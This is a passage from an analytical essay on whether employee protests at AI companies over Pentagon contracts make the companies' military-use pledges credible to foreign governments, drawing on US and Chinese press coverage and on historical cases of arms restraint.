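The best direct evidence that a government takes staff dissent seriously comes from Washington. On 18 March 2026 The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. Two people familiar with the discussions said this was because Google had dropped a military contract in 2018 after employees protested. A former official said the court brief that Google and OpenAI researchers filed supporting Anthropic added to the concern. Some people in the administration feared that Google might agree to broad military use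 and then back out again.

A foreign government would find a pledge more credible only if it reasoned much as the officials did. They saw that Google's staff objected and became less confident that Google would do what their government wanted. They were about to depend on the company, so they had good reason to judge it carefully. The brief seems to have worried them mainly because it reminded them of a time when Google had given in to its staff.

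Israel apparently made a similar judgement when it included protections against boycotts in the Nimbus contract. But both Israel and the Pentagon treated staff dissent as a risk to their supplies and did not want it to succeed.

The Pentagon's doubts did not stop it from signing a deal with Google. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that news of the contract came hours after the staff letter against classified work. Officials may have dealt with their doubts by demanding permissive terms, including Google's duty to adjust its safety filters on request, though no public evidence confirms this. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that Google's staff worried the Pentagon but could not stop the sale.

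The government's lawyers expressed a similar worry when they argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Anthropic replied in a court filing that it did not control Claude inside military systems, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*. This helped its case, but foreign governments could also learn from it that Anthropic had no way to enforce its red lines after delivering a model. A company can't easily persuade foreign governments that it would block misuse of its models if it has assured its own government that it will never interfere.

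### How China read the protests

Chinese media covered the staff protests. According to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, the state-affiliated news outlet The Paper reported that more than 550 Google and OpenAI employees had signed the open letter supporting Anthropic, and presented the signatures as part of a conflict between Silicon Valley and Washington. TMTPost, a business and technology outlet, predicted that in such conflicts power would crush idealists like Anthropic.

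Xinzhi Observatory, a column on the Chinese news site Guancha, took a more favorable view of Anthropic. It argued that the company feared powerful AI in anyone's hands, and so set limits for the Pentagon as well as for Chinese companies. Anthropic would presumably like foreign governments to share this view. But the column traced the limits to the beliefs of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and did not suggest that his staff would enforce them.

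The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* surveyed a wider range of official, semi-official and social media. Many commentators thought that a company's safeguards eventually yield to the state. Some cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause training if a model reached certain danger thresholds. Others asked why anyone should trust American AI if Washington can compel access to it, as Americans have long asked about Chinese technology. Staff dissent is not among the themes the survey describes.

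The Atlantic Council also warns that Beijing wants its public to see American AI governance as chaotic. Chinese officials may privately take the protests more seriously than the press does, or may have ignored them.

Chinese officials' public complaints were about the US government. On 2 March, a Chinese journalist asked about reports that the Pentagon was discussing AI tools to find weaknesses in China's power grids (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, accused Washington of making technology companies serve its military and geopolitical aims (MLex, *China raises 'serious concerns' over reported US AI plans targeting critical infrastructure*, 2026). When reporters asked the defence ministry about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of AI, its spokesman,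 Jiang Bin, insisted on human control of all weapons that use AI (Xinhua, *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'*, 2026).

American staff had not promised to refuse the work Mao was complaining about. The signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" opposed domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight, so a Chinese official could believe every signer and still expect American AI to probe China's power grid.

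Chinese scholars have suggested other sources of reassurance. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told China Daily that users' ethical views affect which AI products they choose, but that outsiders struggle to verify military AI because companies and armed forces keep it secret. Sun wants governments to agree on guardrails they can check, according to *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* (Yang, 2026). In the same article, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University warned that forced militarisation could make existing safety reviews purely cosmetic.

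Rival governments have dismissed much stronger evidence of restraint than a staff protest. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to America, recalled in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were just hiding their programme better. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons, but it secretly expanded its own work.

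Beijing's experience with protests at home may also affect how it interprets protests abroad. In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argues that Chinese leaders allow or suppress nationalist demonstrations partly to influence foreign governments. They allowed anti-American protests after NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but prevented them after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. Officials used to managing protests might suspect Washington of doing the same, though that suspicion would be hard to reconcile with Washington's harsh treatment of Anthropic.

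### Other capitals

Allied governments are better placed to judge whether American staff would refuse. They can speak to researchers privately, and some of those researchers are their citizens. But they may doubt that the US government would let a company act on its staff's objections.

OpenAI has said publicly that it could end its contract with the Pentagon if the Pentagon broke the terms, but that it did not expect to need to. In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that this freedom to leave is the only means of enforcing the terms, and that Anthropic had assumed it had the same freedom. Duffy concludes that a safety promise in a military contract can be trusted only as far as the government is willing to respect the contract and the company's rights.

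Staff can add to this protection, because they can leave even if the company feels unable to end the contract. A government that punishes a company for ending a contract can't punish all of the company's researchers the same way. But if the company keeps the contract, the military keeps the model it already has.

Some governments may decide not to rely on foreign pledges. Chen Liang of Singapore Management University expects both the United States and China to require domestic models in critical infrastructure, according to a summary by the university. A country that can build its own models has less need to judge whether foreign engineers would resign to protect it. Most countries can't build their own, so the question matters more to them.

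### Objections and replies

Foreign governments can see staff dissent much more easily than its effects. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* recounts that Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone contest, apparently because of its ethics review, but officially blamed a lack of "resourcing". If staff did stop the project, Google's explanation hid evidence that could have reassured another government.

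Companies have an obvious reason not to admit that staff can block military work, since doing so would encourage more protests and alarm the Pentagon. But foreign governments don't depend only on press releases, because their diplomats talk to employees and their intelligence services look for secrets. Staff can also demand openness. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees should use "the little leverage that exists" to make the company more transparent about its military work. If they succeeded, that might do more for the company's credibility abroad than a private promise to be careful.

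Another company can also supply what the first one refuses. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), an American official had said by 19 February that one of Anthropic's three rivals had accepted "all lawful use" at any level of secrecy, and a source identified it as xAI. An official also admitted that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the others. By May the Pentagon had agreements covering eight companies.

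A replacement may be worse, though. After Google left Project Maven, defence officials said the work would continue even with lesser experts. The Center for Public Integrity reported that one of them warned that a less capable supplier would build a "far less capable product" and might put troops in danger. In October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had adequately replaced Claude. The military was relying more on OpenAI's models but reportedly struggling to remove Claude from critical systems.

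That reply helps to show that refusal has negative consequences, but it offers foreign governments limited reassurance. A foreign government mainly wants to know what the American state will do to it, and Anthropic could keep its pledge while the Pentagon did the same work with another company's model. Foreigners could be reassured about the country as a whole only if staff at every capable company refused, but critics would then have the most reason to call the refusal a veto.

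American staff can protest openly, while researchers in China face far greater risks if they do. Hsieh Pei-Shiue of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research argues that this gives China an advantage, in a passage translated by ChinaTalk. Hsieh compares the situation to a treaty that barred the United States from having certain land-based missiles while China, which never joined, built up large numbers of them. Hsieh asks whether the world would be safer if all American companies withdrew from defence work and China did not. A user of a Taiwanese forum doubted that DeepSeek's founder would dare tell the Chinese army how it could use his model.

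One-way reassurance can be useful between allies. A German official worried about American surveillance of Germans can be reassured by American engineers' protests whether or not Chinese engineers protest. Between rivals, if only American researchers can refuse, Washington has a reason to weaken their power and Beijing has little reason to offer anything in return. This imbalance does less harm where restraint is in a country's own interest, as when engineers refuse to give a weapon to a model too unreliable to control it.

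China can also offer reassurance without protests. In November 2024, President Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each government could then judge the other's commitment from military doctrine, diplomacy and intelligence. Those methods work whether or not staff object, so they are a substitute for collective refusal and don't show that it works.

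Finally, a government that fears refusal can arrange for more loyal people to do the work. It can require security clearances, pay contractors to build special teams, or favour companies that screen out objectors. Resignations also remove objectors, so a resignation that impresses foreign observers may make another one less likely.

Screening for loyalty shrinks an already small pool of experts. American companies rely on many foreign-born researchers who would find it hard to get a clearance. If a company moved work to a cleared subsidiary or began asking recruits about their politics, a foreign government might also notice and could then trust a pledge less. But if the company needed only a dozen people, it could probably choose them without attracting attention.

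### Which pledges staff could support

Possible staff refusal adds most to the credibility of a pledge not to build something when building it would take many people a long time. Suppose a company pledges not to train a new model to choose human targets. Breaking the pledge might require people to collect special data, design tests, train the model and fix its failures over many months. They would have several chances to refuse, and if they did, the company would have to replace a large group to continue.

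A big project is also harder to hide. In another invented example, each person who knows about a forbidden project has a 2% chance of telling an outsider in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person talks that year is about 10% with five people and about 98% with 200. Most Americans didn't know that the Manhattan Project was building an atomic bomb, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies told Moscow about it. A foreign government can learn that a company has broken a pledge even if nobody protests publicly.

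As AI models do more of the research, a pledge that seems trustworthy when a forbidden project needs 200 people may seem much less trustworthy when it needs only ten. Foreign officials would therefore need to keep reassessing how much human help each forbidden project requires.

The chance that staff might refuse adds less credibility to a promise not to remove a model's safeguards than to some other promises, because a small team may be enough to retrain the model. The rest of the staff could protest if they found out, but that might be after the company had delivered the new version.

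Staff can add very little credibility to a promise about how the military will use a delivered model in secret, as Google employees recognised in the April letter that The Next Web quotes. A threat to resign over a particular use means little if nobody at the company would ever learn of that use. Staff could refuse to supply the next model, but they would be acting on suspicion.

Some Chinese commentators in the Atlantic Council survey make a similar distinction. They accept that companies can choose whether to join defence programmes but deny that companies can control how armies use the technology. A company that wants foreigners to count its staff as a safeguard would therefore do better to promise not to build a particular system than to promise that its customers will not misuse a general one. The promise would also have to cover foreigners explicitly, which the surveillance limits in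 the Pentagon dispute did not.
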